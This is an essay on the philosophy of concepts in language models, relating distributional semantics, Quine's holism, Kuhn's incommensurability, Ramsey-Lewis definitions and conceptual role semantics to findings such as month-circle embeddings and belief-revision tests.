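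If so, two models could give the same answers about dogs even though only one had a single reusable state for dogs. On the representational view, only that model would have the concept DOG, and the training data wouldn't have determined which model it was. But the evidence comes from tiny networks that draw pictures, and extending it to large language models is conjecture. The month circle is weak evidence against that conjecture, because the circle is about as unfractured as a representation can be and appeared in two very different kinds of model.

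These cases make it implausible that the corpus alone determines a model's concepts. The corpus, tokenizer, network design, training procedure and starting values together do determine them, but this is trivial, because running the same program twice gives the same result. At most, the corpus tends to produce certain concepts, and this claim is stronger for the rough layout of common words than for the inferences a model will draw.

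### What the prompt changes

A model's activations also depend on what it is reading. When Karkada and colleagues gave Gemma the word "May" alone, the word's vector lay off the circle of months in every layer, because "may" is also a verb. With the prompt "The month of the year is May", this distortion faded through the layers. It is more natural to say that Gemma had the concept MAY all along, and that the prompt made clear which use of the word was meant, than to say that the prompt gave Gemma a new concept.

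Other prompts are harder to describe in this way. In 2025, Core Francisco Park and colleagues reported on prompts that trace a random walk on a grid. Each square of the grid has a word on it, and the prompt lists the words in the order the walk reaches them. Words on neighbouring squares therefore occur next to each other in the prompt, whatever their relation in the training text. As the model processes more of the prompt, its activations for the words come to reflect the layout of the grid. Karkada and colleagues suggest that the model in effect computes co-occurrence statistics from the prompt.

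So word statistics still shape the activations here, but they come from the prompt rather than the corpus. Training gave the model the ability to learn new relations, which the prompt then supplied. The word on a square probably doesn't express a different concept now. The model presumably retains the word's ordinary meaning, just as a person who uses a bottle cap as a chess pawn keeps the concept BOTTLE CAP.

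Post-training changes the weights, so its effects can last. A base model and the chat assistant made from it share a pretraining corpus, so if they have different concepts, that corpus can't have determined both sets. Neither the month study nor the WordNet study examined a chat assistant, so they don't show how much of the geometry survives post-training. One encouraging case is EmbeddingGemma, which Google derived from its Gemma 3 models to produce a single vector for a whole text. It still showed the geographic pattern among the US states. However, that training had a different purpose, and raters of chatbot answers are unlikely to object to a map of the states.

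### Whether meaning comes first

The argument so far has run from text to concepts, but someone could object that in human language, meaning explains the text. People write "ski" near "December" because of what the words mean and because there is snow in December. If meaning and the world produce the statistics, then the statistics are evidence of meaning, as footprints are evidence of a walker, but meaning does not consist of them. On this view, a distributional model is a kind of reverse engineering. Grindrod and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say that a full defence of a distributional theory of meaning would have to answer it. Lenci, in *What distributional semantics can (and cannot) tell us about meaning*, also treats it as an open question whether co-occurrence is more than a shallow stand-in for meaning.

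The explanation of the month circle fits the objection rather well, because its hidden variable is the time of year, and the year had seasons long before anyone wrote about them. A meaning can also change before the text does. In August 2006 astronomers adopted a definition of "planet" that excluded Pluto. For anyone who accepted the definition, the word's meaning had changed by the end of the meeting, while nearly all existing text about Pluto still described it as a planet.

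A supporter of the distributional view can answer that usage also changes meaning. Grindrod and colleagues mention "awful", which once meant something like "awe-inspiring" and now means "very bad". Without anyone deciding to change the meaning, people used the word in slightly different contexts, others learned it from them, and over many repetitions the old meaning disappeared. Since each generation learns words largely from the previous generation's usage, neither meaning nor distribution may always come first.

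Who is right matters much less for a language model. Even if people's meanings produced every statistic in the corpus, the corpus could still have produced the model's concepts, as a footprint can produce a plaster cast. So the objection doesn't count against the claim that the corpus causes the model's concepts, or the claim that it determines them. It does count against constitution, the claim that a concept is nothing but its statistical relations, because it suggests that statistics and meaning can differ. Karkada and colleagues' own data contain examples. The curve of years has kinks at the two world wars, which Wikipedia covers in enormous detail, yet 1943 is no further from 1944 than 1953 is from 1954. If constitution were true, the kink would be part of what "1943" means to the model, and there would be no sense in which the curve was distorted there. It seems better to say that the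 model has a slightly distorted representation of evenly spaced years, but this requires a standard of correctness that doesn't come from the counts.

### What a training objective leaves open

People who argue about the corpus often commit the redescription fallacy by claiming that a model trained to predict words can only have learned relations between words. Millière and Buckner trace the fallacy to two mistakes. One is forgetting that post-training optimises a model for more than predicting the next token. The other is treating the objective that shaped a system as a complete description of what the system does.

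The second mistake matters more here because it would be a mistake even about a base model. For example, word2vec's objective rewards a network for telling real pairs of words from fake ones, and includes nothing about circles or seasons. The network still arranges the months in a circle, because that is an efficient way to get the pairs right when there are far fewer numbers than pairs. A larger network can then use the circle for other tasks, such as working out which month comes five months after November. Describing the system only as telling pairs apart would be accurate, but would leave out the circle and its other uses, which are the parts relevant to a theory of concepts.

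The training text still matters. Millière and Buckner point out that researchers can often trace a surprising ability back to the data afterwards, and that it isn't very mysterious if a model trained on thousands of recorded chess games produces plausible moves. They also accept that the data and the objective limit what a model can learn. Piantadosi and Hill go further and deny that the training data settle what a model's words mean. The fallacy is only in inferring what a model can't contain from how it was trained.

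Karkada and colleagues avoided that step by deriving mathematically, from the statistics and the objective, what the network should learn, and then checking whether it did. For most concepts nobody can do this yet, so the only way to find out what training produced is to test the trained model and look inside it. If we know that a model was trained on thousands of chess games, we can predict that it will suggest reasonable moves, but not whether it keeps track of the board.

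## How theories give terms their meaning, and whether a corpus does the same

In the 1950s, linguists thought a word could get its meaning from other words, and philosophers of science were coming to a similar view of terms like "electron" and "force". Nobody can point at an electron, so the word's meaning has to come from something else. If it comes from the surrounding physics, then a model that has only processed text may be better placed to have the concept ELECTRON than the concept RED.

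### Observation terms and linking rules

The logical positivists, a group of philosophers centred on Vienna in the 1920s and 1930s, divided the vocabulary of science in two. Observation terms, such as "blue" and "colder than", get their meaning from experience. Theoretical terms, such as "electron" and "temperature", get theirs indirectly, through rules that link them to observation terms. One such rule might be that if the column in a thermometer rises, the temperature of the liquid around it has risen.

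The positivists at first hoped to define every theoretical term in this way, but even "soluble" caused trouble. Suppose a thing is soluble if it meets the condition "if someone puts it in water, it dissolves". In standard logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so a wooden match that burns up without ever touching water counts as soluble. In 1936 Rudolf Carnap offered a weaker rule: if someone puts a thing in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. The rule works for sugar but gives no answer for the match, so it fixes only part of the word's meaning. Kuukkanen (2006), in *Meaning Change in the Context of Thomas S. Kuhn’s Philosophy*, describes how Carnap later accepted theoretical language as legitimate in its own right, which meant that some terms get their meaning partly from their place in a theory.

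The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) gives a good argument for this view. Every way of measuring the force on an object relies on some law of mechanics. A spring balance, for example, works only if the spring obeys Hooke's law, which says that it stretches in proportion to the force. Someone who rejected all of these laws would have no way to tell what forces were acting, and it's hard to see what they could mean by "force". By contrast, a person can measure distance with a ruler without relying on mechanics.

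### Bachelors, brick houses and Neptune

Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, attacked two assumptions behind the positivists' picture. One was that some truths are *analytic* and depend only on what their words mean, while others are *synthetic* and also depend on facts. "No bachelor is married" is supposed to be analytic, and "There are brick houses on Elm Street" synthetic. The other assumption was that each synthetic statement has its own set of possible experiences that would count for or against it.

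If we replace "bachelor" with its synonym "unmarried man", "No bachelor is married" becomes "No unmarried man is married", which is true by logic alone. Quine asked what makes the two expressions synonyms. Dictionary entries don't, because lexicographers only report how people already use the words. Nor is it enough that we can swap the expressions without making a true sentence false. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" may pass that test in ordinary factual sentences, if every creature with one organ has the other, yet they differ in meaning. Adding "necessarily" would separate them, since it isn't a necessary truth that creatures with hearts have kidneys. But Quine thought that nobody could understand this use of "necessarily" without already understanding "analytic". (Harris's test with "oculist" and "eye-doctor" also involved swapping words, but he was interested in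 what people would naturally say, not in what would stay true.)

Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied in 1956 that people largely agree on which new sentences to call analytic, so they must be distinguishing something. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* (2014), philosophers have grown more hopeful about finding a workable version of the analytic-synthetic distinction, but their proposals remain controversial.

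An episode from astronomy illustrates Quine's objection to the other assumption. In the early nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the path that astronomers had calculated from Newton's laws. Their calculation also assumed that no unknown planet was pulling on it. If *H* is Newton's laws, *A* is that assumption and *O* is the predicted path, then

(*H* and *A*) implies *O*; not *O*; therefore not *H* or not *A*.

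Astronomers gave up *A*, and in 1846 they found Neptune. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted orbit, some of them predicted another planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein explained Mercury's orbit in 1915 by replacing *H*. Logic did not determine which statement to give up in either case.

Quine concluded that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". He compared our knowledge to a fabric that touches experience only at its edges. The statement about Elm Street is near the edge, and we could easily drop it after a walk down the street. Logic and mathematics are near the middle. We are reluctant to revise them because so much else would have to change, but Quine held that no statement is immune to revision. Some people had even proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, the principle that either a statement or its negation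 is true, to simplify quantum mechanics.

So far, the argument is about evidence. Extending it to meaning requires the assumption that a statement's meaning is the way experience could confirm or refute it. On that assumption, if only whole theories can be tested against experience, only whole theories have meaning in the full sense. Someone who rejects the assumption can accept the lesson of the Neptune example and still think that "planet" has a meaning of its own. Quine later called his statement of holism "needlessly strong", although Verhaegh argues in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that Quine never changed his mind about its scope.

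### The sunrise and the collision

Quine left room for statements close to experience. In *Patterns of Discovery* (1958), Norwood Russell Hanson questioned whether scientists with different theories even have the same experiences. Tycho Brahe thought the sun moved around the earth, and Johannes Kepler thought the earth moved around the sun. Hanson suggested that when both watch the sun come up, Tycho sees the sun rising and Kepler sees the earth turning. He thought it too simple to say that they see the same thing and interpret it differently, though he conceded that they must also see the same thing in some prior sense. A positivist could build on this concession, because both men could agree that the gap between the sun and the horizon is growing.

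Paul Feyerabend went further and held that all terms are theoretical. If so, the positivists' linking rules only connect some theoretical terms to others. Carnap had already admitted that there is no sharp line between observation and theory, so Feyerabend was challenging the claim that some terms are purely observational.

Kuhn (1962), in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, drew a similar moral from the history of science. He argued that scientific revolutions don't simply add to what scientists knew before, and that the meanings of central terms change with the theory. His best-known example is MASS. In Newton's mechanics, an object's momentum is *mv*, its mass times its velocity. In Einstein's special relativity, it is

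*p* = *mv* / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. Lecture notes from NYU combine *m* with the square root to get a "relativistic mass", which grows with speed. At 60% of the speed of light, the square root is 0.8, so an object whose mass at rest is 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms.

Many physicists now avoid relativistic mass and use "mass" only for rest mass, the *m* in the formula, which doesn't depend on speed. Kuhn's example is still about more than vocabulary, because rest mass also behaves differently from Newton's mass. Suppose two 1-kilogram lumps, each moving at 60% of the speed of light, meet head-on and stick together. The combined lump stands still and keeps all the energy, so its rest mass is 2.5 kilograms, whereas Newton would have said 2.

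| | Same at any speed? | Same total before and after the collision? |
|---|---|---|
| Newtonian mass | Yes | Yes (2 kg) |
| Rest mass | Yes | No (2 kg, then 2.5 kg) |
| Relativistic mass | No | Yes (2.5 kg) |

Mass has two roles in Newton's theory, and no single quantity in relativity fills both. This seems a stronger argument that the concept changed than the fact that mass increases with speed. Someone who thinks the concept stayed the same can answer that Newton's equations follow from Einstein's, as a very good approximation, at low speeds. Kuhn replied that the *m* in the derived equations is still Einstein's, so the derived theory is not quite Newton's.

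Kuhn and Feyerabend called such theories *incommensurable*, meaning that they lack a common measure. Many critics took this to mean that nobody could compare them at all. Donald Davidson objected that different points of view make sense only on a common system of coordinates, and that having one would mean they weren't so different after all. The collision partly supports him, because followers of Newton and Einstein would expect different scale readings for the combined lump. But theories can be comparable without being translatable. According to Fuller's *Kuhn and the Mystery of Constituting Thought, Word and Deed*, Kuhn said he differed from Quine in giving up the idea that everything is translatable, whereas Quine gave up the idea of common meanings. On Kuhn's view, a historian can learn Newton's language as a second language, even where it doesn't translate into the first.

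### Hesse's network

Mary Hesse looked for a position between the positivists and Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Inference* (1974), she gave up the idea of a neutral observation language but kept the idea that scientific terms have empirical content. In her network model, terms are linked both to experience and to one another. For example, a child learns "fish" from examples that adults point out, and counts whales as fish because they look alike. Later the child learns generalisations about gills, warm blood and milk. These fit together much better if whales are mammals, so the child stops calling whales fish, even though that was a good use of the word at the time.

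Any single judgement in the network can be corrected in this way, but not all of them at once, because the generalisations themselves rest on examples. "Electron" then differs from "fish" only in degree, depending more on generalisations and less on examples. This seems the most plausible of the post-positivist accounts because it explains how theory can change what we say we see without implying that we could say anything we liked.

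### Defining a term by its place in a theory

None of these accounts gives a recipe for working out what a particular theoretical term means. Frank Ramsey suggested one, Carnap developed it, and David Lewis gave it its standard form in 1970. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, illustrates it with "atom". Suppose that our theory of atoms makes three claims: they are the smallest parts of matter separable by chemical means, there is a different kind for each element, and different kinds combine in simple whole-number ratios. We replace "atom" with a variable *x* and write *T*(*x*) for the result. The definition is then

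atom = the *x* such that *T*(*x*)

or, in plain words, whatever it is that does all this. The definition contains other terms, such as "matter" and "separable", which Lewis assumed we understood before the theory came along. They don't have to be observation terms, so the method avoids the argument about where observation ends.

Papineau shows that such a definition doesn't make the theory true by meaning alone. Given the definition, the theory is equivalent to the claim that there is exactly one *x* such that *T*(*x*), and chemists could have found that there was no such thing. The definition guarantees only the much weaker claim that if there is exactly one such *x*, then atoms are it.

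The method can also define several terms at once. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning bodies release a substance called phlogiston. In 1774 Joseph Priestley produced a gas in which candles burned unusually brightly, which he called "dephlogisticated air", meaning air without phlogiston. We can define both terms by saying that there is exactly one pair (*x*, *y*) such that burning bodies release *x*, *y* is air without *x*, and things burn most brightly in *y*. "Phlogiston" refers to *x* and "dephlogisticated air" to *y*. Burning bodies release no such substance, so there is no such pair, and neither term refers to anything. Papineau thinks this is the right result for "phlogiston". It is harder to accept for "dephlogisticated air", because Priestley had produced a real gas, oxygen.

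### When an imprecise definition matters

The method needs a list of defining claims, and Quine's arguments suggest that nothing determines which claims belong on it. Papineau explains how this can lead to holism. On this argument, theories fix the meanings of some terms, and we can't separate the claims that define a term from those that don't, so all the claims contribute equally to its meaning. Papineau accepts that there is no sharp line, but he concludes that the definitions are imprecise and that this usually does no harm.

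Nobody needs to decide whether the definition of "atom" includes the claim that hydrogen atoms are lighter than those of any other element, because the same things count as atoms either way. But it does matter whether the definition includes the claim that atoms are indivisible, because if it does, there are no atoms, and if it doesn't, there are atoms and physicists have split them. Papineau advises making the definition more precise in such cases, which is more or less what physicists did when they stopped requiring atoms to be indivisible.

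MASS is a harder case of the same kind. If we define Newton's "mass" by both roles in the table, it refers to nothing. Lewis allowed a term to refer to whatever comes closest to fitting its definition, but rest mass and relativistic mass each fit one role, so neither fits better. In 1973 Hartry Field concluded that Newton's word partially referred to both. The two differ by less than one part in a trillion for an aeroplane at 250 metres per second, so the imprecision did no harm for more than two centuries.

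Papineau's example of harmful imprecision is a debate about whether beliefs exist. Stephen Stich and others had argued that if the mind is a certain kind of neural network, there are no beliefs, because none of its states has the internal causal structure that people ascribe to beliefs. Papineau thinks it is indeterminate whether there would be beliefs in that case, because our use of "belief" doesn't settle whether that structure is part of its definition. "Concept" could be imprecise in the same way, and then some disputes about whether a model has concepts would have no answer until people tightened the definition.

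### From a theory to a corpus

Grindrod and colleagues call distributional models holistic because the models represent a word's meaning by its relations to other words. They mention Duhem and Quine as one strand in the history of holism and Saussure as another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on holism also lists distributional theories, which it associates with large language models, among the views that lead to holism. Neither source works out the comparison between a corpus and a scientific theory, so a detailed version is a reconstruction that goes beyond what they defend.

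The comparison between theories and corpora assumes that relations fix meaning. For "atom", the relations are claims that connect atoms with elements and chemical separation. For a word in a distributional model, they are facts about which words occur near which others. People who think meaning causes distribution would reject this assumption.

It also needs the premise that no privileged group of relations does the defining. The parallel is close here, because pretraining adjusts a model's weights in the same way for "bachelors are unmarried" as for "bachelors are untidy", and nothing marks one as a definition. People may even write the second more often, because everyone already knows the first. The calendar circle also supports the parallel, since it remained when the entries for pairs of months were removed. Some relations can still contribute more than others. Strongly seasonal words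 did more than random ones to put the months in order, just as some claims about atoms matter more than others.

The third premise is that observation alone defines no term. It is true of both, but for different reasons. Hesse's "fish" has links to experience as well as to other terms, while a base model's "fish" has no direct links to experience at all. A supporter of the parallel could say that the links are there at second hand, because the corpus contains reports by people who looked at fish. The Ramsey-Lewis method makes the difficulty clearer. It replaces new terms with variables but keeps some terms that we already understand, and it isn't obvious which words in a corpus could play that part. (If we replaced every word with a variable, the remaining structure might fix too little, an objection that applies to all purely relational accounts.)

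Grindrod and colleagues also point out that, for Quine, theoretical sentences get their meaning from the theory as a whole, whereas distributional models start with words and need a further procedure to represent sentences. Quine's view and these models are therefore holistic in different senses, although both face the worry that changing one meaning would change all the others.

### What a theory has that a corpus lacks

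A theory consists of claims that are true or false. A count of how often "phlogiston" occurs near "burning" can be correct even if there is no phlogiston. The Ramsey-Lewis method requires claims, so it can't be applied to such counts alone. A corpus does contain many claims, but they don't form a single theory, because they come from sources as varied as Newton, Einstein, astrology, novels about faster-than-light travel and students' wrong answers. Nothing could fit a definition of "mass" that combined all of them.

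Occurring together is also different from implication. "Phlogiston" probably occurs near "oxygen" often, because historians explain that one replaced the other. "Whale" and "fish" occur together in sentences like "Whales aren't fish." Unlike a law of physics, a table of counts doesn't specify what follows from what.

This objection is much stronger against a table of counts than against a language model. A model that predicts the next word well has to treat "whales are fish" and "whales aren't fish" differently, and distinguishing a physics textbook from a novel helps it predict. The counts contain no laws, but concluding from this that the network can't draw the inferences those laws support would repeat the redescription fallacy.

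The remaining difference is that scientists can make observations. When Uranus departed from its predicted orbit, astronomers pointed a telescope at where Neptune was predicted to be. A base model can process a report of that observation but can't make one of its own. If two theories fit the existing text equally well, a scientist can look for an experiment that separates them, while the model depends on someone else to report the result. It isn't clear that this prevents the model from having the concept. Most people who have the concept ELECTRON have never done an experiment on electrons either, but they rely on others who have, and could in principle check for themselves.

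### Phlogiston and oxygen in one corpus

Suppose we train a model on the writings of phlogiston chemists, on those of Lavoisier and his successors, and on later histories of both. It isn't obvious how many concepts the model would acquire.

PHLOGISTON and OXYGEN should count as two concepts, because burning bodies were supposed to release phlogiston, whereas they combine with oxygen. A historian has both concepts but believes that only oxygen exists. A well-trained model should be able to do something similar, because the two words appear in different contexts and different things follow from claims that use them.

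"Dephlogisticated air" is a harder case. Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that Priestley's phrase sometimes referred to oxygen, as when he described breathing the gas he had made, and sometimes to nothing, as when he explained what the gas was. If Kitcher is right, even Priestley's own usage varied with context, and a model that treated the phrase as "oxygen" in one passage and as an obsolete idea in another would represent his usage accurately.

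Words shared by rival theories, such as "combustion" and "mass", are the best test of whether a corpus gives terms their meaning the way a theory does. Word2vec gives "mass" a single vector that averages over Newtonian and relativistic passages, and nobody has ever held a theory that matches the average. A transformer can represent the word differently in each passage. Whether it then has two concepts of mass, or one concept with two sets of beliefs, depends on whether theories fix meaning. People disagree about this even for Newton and Einstein, so looking inside a model won't settle it.

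We can still test whether the model keeps the theories apart by asking it for the mass of the two lumps after the collision, first under Newton's assumptions and then under Einstein's. If it does, it should answer 2 kilograms and then 2.5. Researchers could also take the model's state for "mass" from a Newtonian passage, put it into a relativistic one and see whether the answer changes from 2.5 to 2. If the same swap worked across many problems, the model would have two reusable states, with the context determining which one it used, and it would be misleading to speak of one concept per context. If instead the model gave muddled answers, such as that a burning metal releases its phlogiston into the oxygen, it would more likely have a single concept that mixes the theories and that no chemist ever held.

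Rival theories also disagree about which facts are problems. According to *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Lavoisier saw a counterinstance to phlogiston theory where Priestley had seen a puzzle that the theory had solved. To represent both theories, a model therefore has to represent what each side took to be evidence, as well as what each side said about burning.

### A test of Quine's web

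Quine's picture also raises the question of how a system responds to surprises. In *Epistemology of Language Models*, Kim and Thorne (2024) tested whether models protect general knowledge by blaming a conflict on something more peripheral. They took 1,709 general facts from a school science collection and had GPT-3.5 generate an observation that conflicted with each, along with possible explanations. They then filtered and edited its output by hand. For the fact that young amphibians live in water, for example, the observation was of a young amphibian living on land.

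In one task, the model had to choose whether the best explanation was that young amphibians don't live in water or that something like the availability of food had drawn this one onto land. In another, it had to choose whether to revise the statement that young amphibians live in water or the statement that no unusual predators or competition had driven this one ashore. In the last, it wrote its own conclusion. The score is the percentage of cases in which the model attributed the conflict to the circumstances or the observation rather than to the general fact.

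| Model | Explaining | Revising | Writing a conclusion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 83.1 | 7.1 | 9.9 |
| Phi-2 | 90.9 | 62.0 | 17.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 83.7 | 23.2 | 15.0 |
| GPT-4 | 79.5 | 15.6 | 32.5 |

Explaining and revising involve almost the same choice, yet GPT-4 protected the general fact about five times as often when explaining. Kim and Thorne conclude that the models only partly fit Quine's picture. They also tested ten people, five on each task, with 100 questions per person. All five who chose explanations protected the general fact more than half the time, but only three of the five who chose revisions did, so people weren't entirely consistent either.

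The experiment is a weaker test of holism than it appears. "Young amphibians do not live in water" is a poor explanation of one animal on land, so a model could reject it just for being a hasty generalisation. And if someone did find a young amphibian on land, it would be sensible to revise the claim that they all live in water. Quine's examples of central knowledge were logic, mathematics and highly theoretical physics, not facts about where animals live. He also allowed that we could revise any statement, so neither choice would contradict his view. The large gap does show that these models either had no stable preference about what to give up or had one that the wording of the question overrode.

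Kim and Thorne also trained GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, on false versions of various statements. Training on direct denials succeeded about as often for general facts as for particular ones. Training only on conflicting observations left the general facts largely in place, but Kim and Thorne warn that this may only mean the model failed to infer what the observations implied. In Quine's web, changing one belief should lead to changes in connected ones, so such failures are more relevant to holism than a preference for one answer over another.

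All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so their scores may not apply to newer ones. The models in the more recent experiment with an invented law of decay showed a different tendency, falling back on standard physics. That looks more like a core that resists revision, although it could also be a habit of using familiar formulas. To tell these apart, researchers could ask models to accept invented laws that conflict with standard physics to different degrees, while keeping the required calculations equally unfamiliar. If Quine's picture fits the models, they should most resist the laws that would force the most changes elsewhere.

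## Conceptual role, and whether holistic concepts can be shared

Quine's web was about which beliefs a person would give up. *Conceptual role semantics* uses a similar web to explain what makes a concept the one it is. On this view, a thinker's concept is DOG because of when they apply it, what they conclude from it and how it affects what they do next. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics* describes all versions of the view as locating content in how an item is used, rather than in what it is made of or what accompanies it.

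The view appeals to people who think that language models have concepts, because a model might learn a concept's role from text. But if that role depends on everything else a thinker believes, it's hard to see how two people could have the same concept, let alone a person and a model.

### Felix the cat

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, defined a symbol's conceptual role as its causal role in reasoning and deliberation, including how it combines with other symbols to connect sensory input to behavior. This role excludes many of the symbol's causes and effects. Block compared it to the culinary role of herring, which includes their effects on people's dinners but not on the amusement of penguins.

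Suppose a thinker has an inner sentence, FELIX IS A CAT → FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. According to Block, the arrow means "if … then" because of how the sentence interacts with others. If the thinker also has FELIX IS A CAT, they tend to add FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. If they have FELIX IS NOT AN ANIMAL, they tend to add FELIX IS NOT A CAT. And if they wonder whether Felix is an animal, they tend to check whether he is a cat. A symbol with a different shape would mean the same thing if it had the same effects.

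Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, points out that people learn "force" and "mass" together by using them to solve problems, not from definitions in other terms. The Ramsey-Lewis method also defines such terms together, but it uses the claims of a theory, which can be written down even if nobody reasons with them, whereas a conceptual role exists only where something reasons with the concept.

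Block called his view a framework more than a theory, and its main gap is that he couldn't say which inferences count toward a concept's role. If one person infers DANGEROUS from TIGER and another doesn't, they may just have different beliefs about tigers. If they disagree about whether tigers are animals, it is less clear whether they share the concept. Counting only the inferences that hold by definition doesn't help much, because that leaves out the inference from CAT to PURRS, and without inferences like it, CAT and DOG seem to have the same role. Block guessed that a scientific theory would replace sameness of meaning with degrees of similarity.

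Block's roles consist of what a thinker tends to do. The philosopher Robert Brandom instead defines content by what a speaker ought to do. On his view, known as *inferentialism*, anyone who says that Rex is a dog takes on a commitment to Rex's being an animal, even if they never think about it. They also lose their entitlement to say that Rex is a cat. If they say it anyway, other speakers can hold them to their earlier claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with gold. People differ in what they infer about its atomic number, but they should all infer the same thing.

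### From postage stamps to language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that models have probably learned important parts of conceptual roles. They begin with cases where meaning doesn't depend on particular objects in the world. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful even though no such machine can exist. A treaty stays valid even if someone burns the paper it is written on. Most people have never thought about postage stamps that are made of clear glass, are larger than a house or are made from pheromones by intelligent ants, but they can understand all of these as stamps. Their concept of a stamp therefore can't come from a list of the actual stamps they know.

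Piantadosi and Hill suggest that people identify a postage stamp by its role. People pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. This role links POSTAGE STAMP to PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY, and a change in one of these affects the others. When credit cards became a way to pay, people could see at once that they could buy stamps with them, without anyone having to redefine "stamp".

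Piantadosi and Hill then argue that text is evidence of these roles, because people used their concepts to produce it. They compare this to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which gravity caused. They also mention a surprising result about dynamical systems, that researchers can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a system that varies in several dimensions from a record of just one of them over time. In the same way, text may preserve more of the thinking behind it than we would expect.

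If text is evidence of conceptual roles, a network that learns to predict text could acquire those roles. Piantadosi and Hill treat whether models do so as an empirical question. They think the answer is partly yes, because models can tell coherent stories, answer factual questions and solve quantitative problems.

The analogies show only that learning roles from text is possible. A corpus could fit several different sets of roles, just as a single roughly circular orbit fits many different laws of force. But Piantadosi and Hill claim less than people sometimes think. They say models lack parts of the human roles, and they treat reference as one optional part of a role, important for some concepts but not others.

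They also hold that nobody can tell what a model's concepts mean from its architecture, training data or objective. Roles are relations among internal states, so we have to examine those relations. This rules out both the quick argument that a model trained only on text can't mean anything and the argument that a model must have human concepts because it was trained on so much human writing.

By this standard, some of their evidence is indirect. They cite models' success on tasks, and studies in which distances between word vectors resemble people's similarity judgments. Distances are relations between internal states, but one state can be near another without following from it. The experiment in which Anthropic's researchers swapped a model's vector for France with the one for China is more direct evidence, because it showed what the state leads to. But across all the concepts the researchers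 tried, swaps at normal strength worked less than half the time.

### Doctors, nurses and surgeons

The weakest step in the argument is the one from predicting words to drawing inferences. Suppose that, in 10,000 passages of text, "doctor" appears in 500, "nurse" in 200 and both words in 100. If the words were independent, we would expect both in only 10 passages. Each word therefore helps predict the other, but "Ana is a doctor" doesn't imply "Ana is a nurse", or the other way round.

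Now suppose that "surgeon" appears in 100 passages, 50 of which also contain "doctor". We would expect 5 by chance, so this pair also occurs together ten times as often as expected, which gives it the same pointwise mutual information as "doctor" and "nurse", about 3.3 bits. But "Ana is a surgeon" does imply "Ana is a doctor". So a pair of words that supports an inference can have the same score as a pair that doesn't.

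More text wouldn't solve this. The score for "surgeon" and "doctor" is the same in either order, and so is the cosine between their vectors, but the inference goes only from "surgeon" to "doctor".

In Hartry Field's version of conceptual role, which Block discusses, two sentences have the same role if they have the same conditional probability relative to every other sentence. These probabilities are degrees of belief, which can differ from how often words appear together. Someone who learns that Ana is a doctor will think it very unlikely that she is also a nurse, but in the invented corpus, the word "nurse" appears in 20% of the passages that contain "doctor" and in only 2% of passages overall. A language model computes the conditional probabilities of tokens given earlier tokens, so it doesn't automatically have roles in Field's sense.

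Still, a next-token predictor has resources that a table of pairs lacks. Take the passage "Ana was the doctor on duty and Ben was the nurse. At midnight the doctor went home, so the only one left was". The next word should be "Ben", and the strong association between "doctor" and "nurse" doesn't help to predict it. The model has to connect Ana with the doctor, register that she has left and work out who remains, or do something equivalent. Text contains many passages like this, and training rewards a network for predicting them correctly.

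The reward doesn't guarantee that the network gets them right by inference, since the network could learn to give whichever name came last in the passage. The hundred copies of BERT show how much this matters. They did about equally well on familiar sentences but differed widely on whether "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". A network that relies on shared words will treat the first sentence as implying the second, because both contain the same words.

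So prediction can amount to inference, but we have to check each case. Block's example suggests a test using invented words, which have never appeared together. We tell a model that every zolt is a frane. If we then tell it that Kim is a zolt, it should conclude that she is a frane. If we instead tell it that Kim isn't a frane, it should conclude that she isn't a zolt. But if we tell it only that Kim is a frane, it shouldn't conclude that she is a zolt. A model that relied on association would draw this wrong conclusion as readily as the correct ones.

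### Senses, actions and mistakes

Millière and Buckner raise a different objection, which would apply even to a model that passed every such test. Block's conceptual roles run from sensory inputs to behavioural outputs, and a language model has neither in any straightforward sense.

One reply is that Block's own roles stop at the skin. They begin with signals from the sense organs and end with signals to the muscles, so a defender could say that tokens play both parts for a model. That gives the model's states a role, but a role between tokens and tokens isn't the same as one between eyes and hands. How much is missing depends on the concept. Almost everything about the role of AND concerns how it combines with other thoughts, while much of the role of RED concerns seeing. (Block calls his roles "short-armed". The philosopher Gilbert Harman prefers "long-armed" roles, which reach out to the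 red objects themselves, and a text-only model would be further from having those.)

Piantadosi and Hill reply that part of a conceptual role is enough for some meaning. People had a concept of water long before they knew that water was H₂O, and chemistry made that concept richer. Piantadosi and Hill see no reason why a system with a single source of input should lack meaning entirely, although they expect that perception and action would make its concepts more like ours.

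Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing in early childhood. Block discusses whether conceptual role semantics can explain how she and a sighted person could mean the same by "Water tastes great", given that none of her thoughts was connected with sights or sounds. If she had the concept WATER, those connections aren't necessary for having it. But she could still drink water and feel it on her hands. Her case shows that a thinker can have the concept without some of the senses, whereas a text-only model would need to have it without any.

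Millière and Buckner also suggest that models may only simulate inferential roles, without the normative force that makes an inference correct or incorrect. It isn't clear what a simulation would lack on Block's causal version, because a model's states have the role if they have the right causes and effects in its reasoning, just as a wooden wheel is a real wheel if it turns and carries a load.

The objection is stronger against Brandom's version, because a pattern of causes doesn't amount to a commitment. If a chat assistant says that Rex is a dog and then denies that he is an animal, a user can point out the conflict, and the assistant will often withdraw one of the claims. That is at least part of what people do when they hold one another to their commitments. But the assistant's weights don't change, so the correction usually lasts only as long as the conversation. This may not be decisive,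 since a person with severe amnesia can't remember a correction either, and we still treat what they say as assertions that can be right or wrong.

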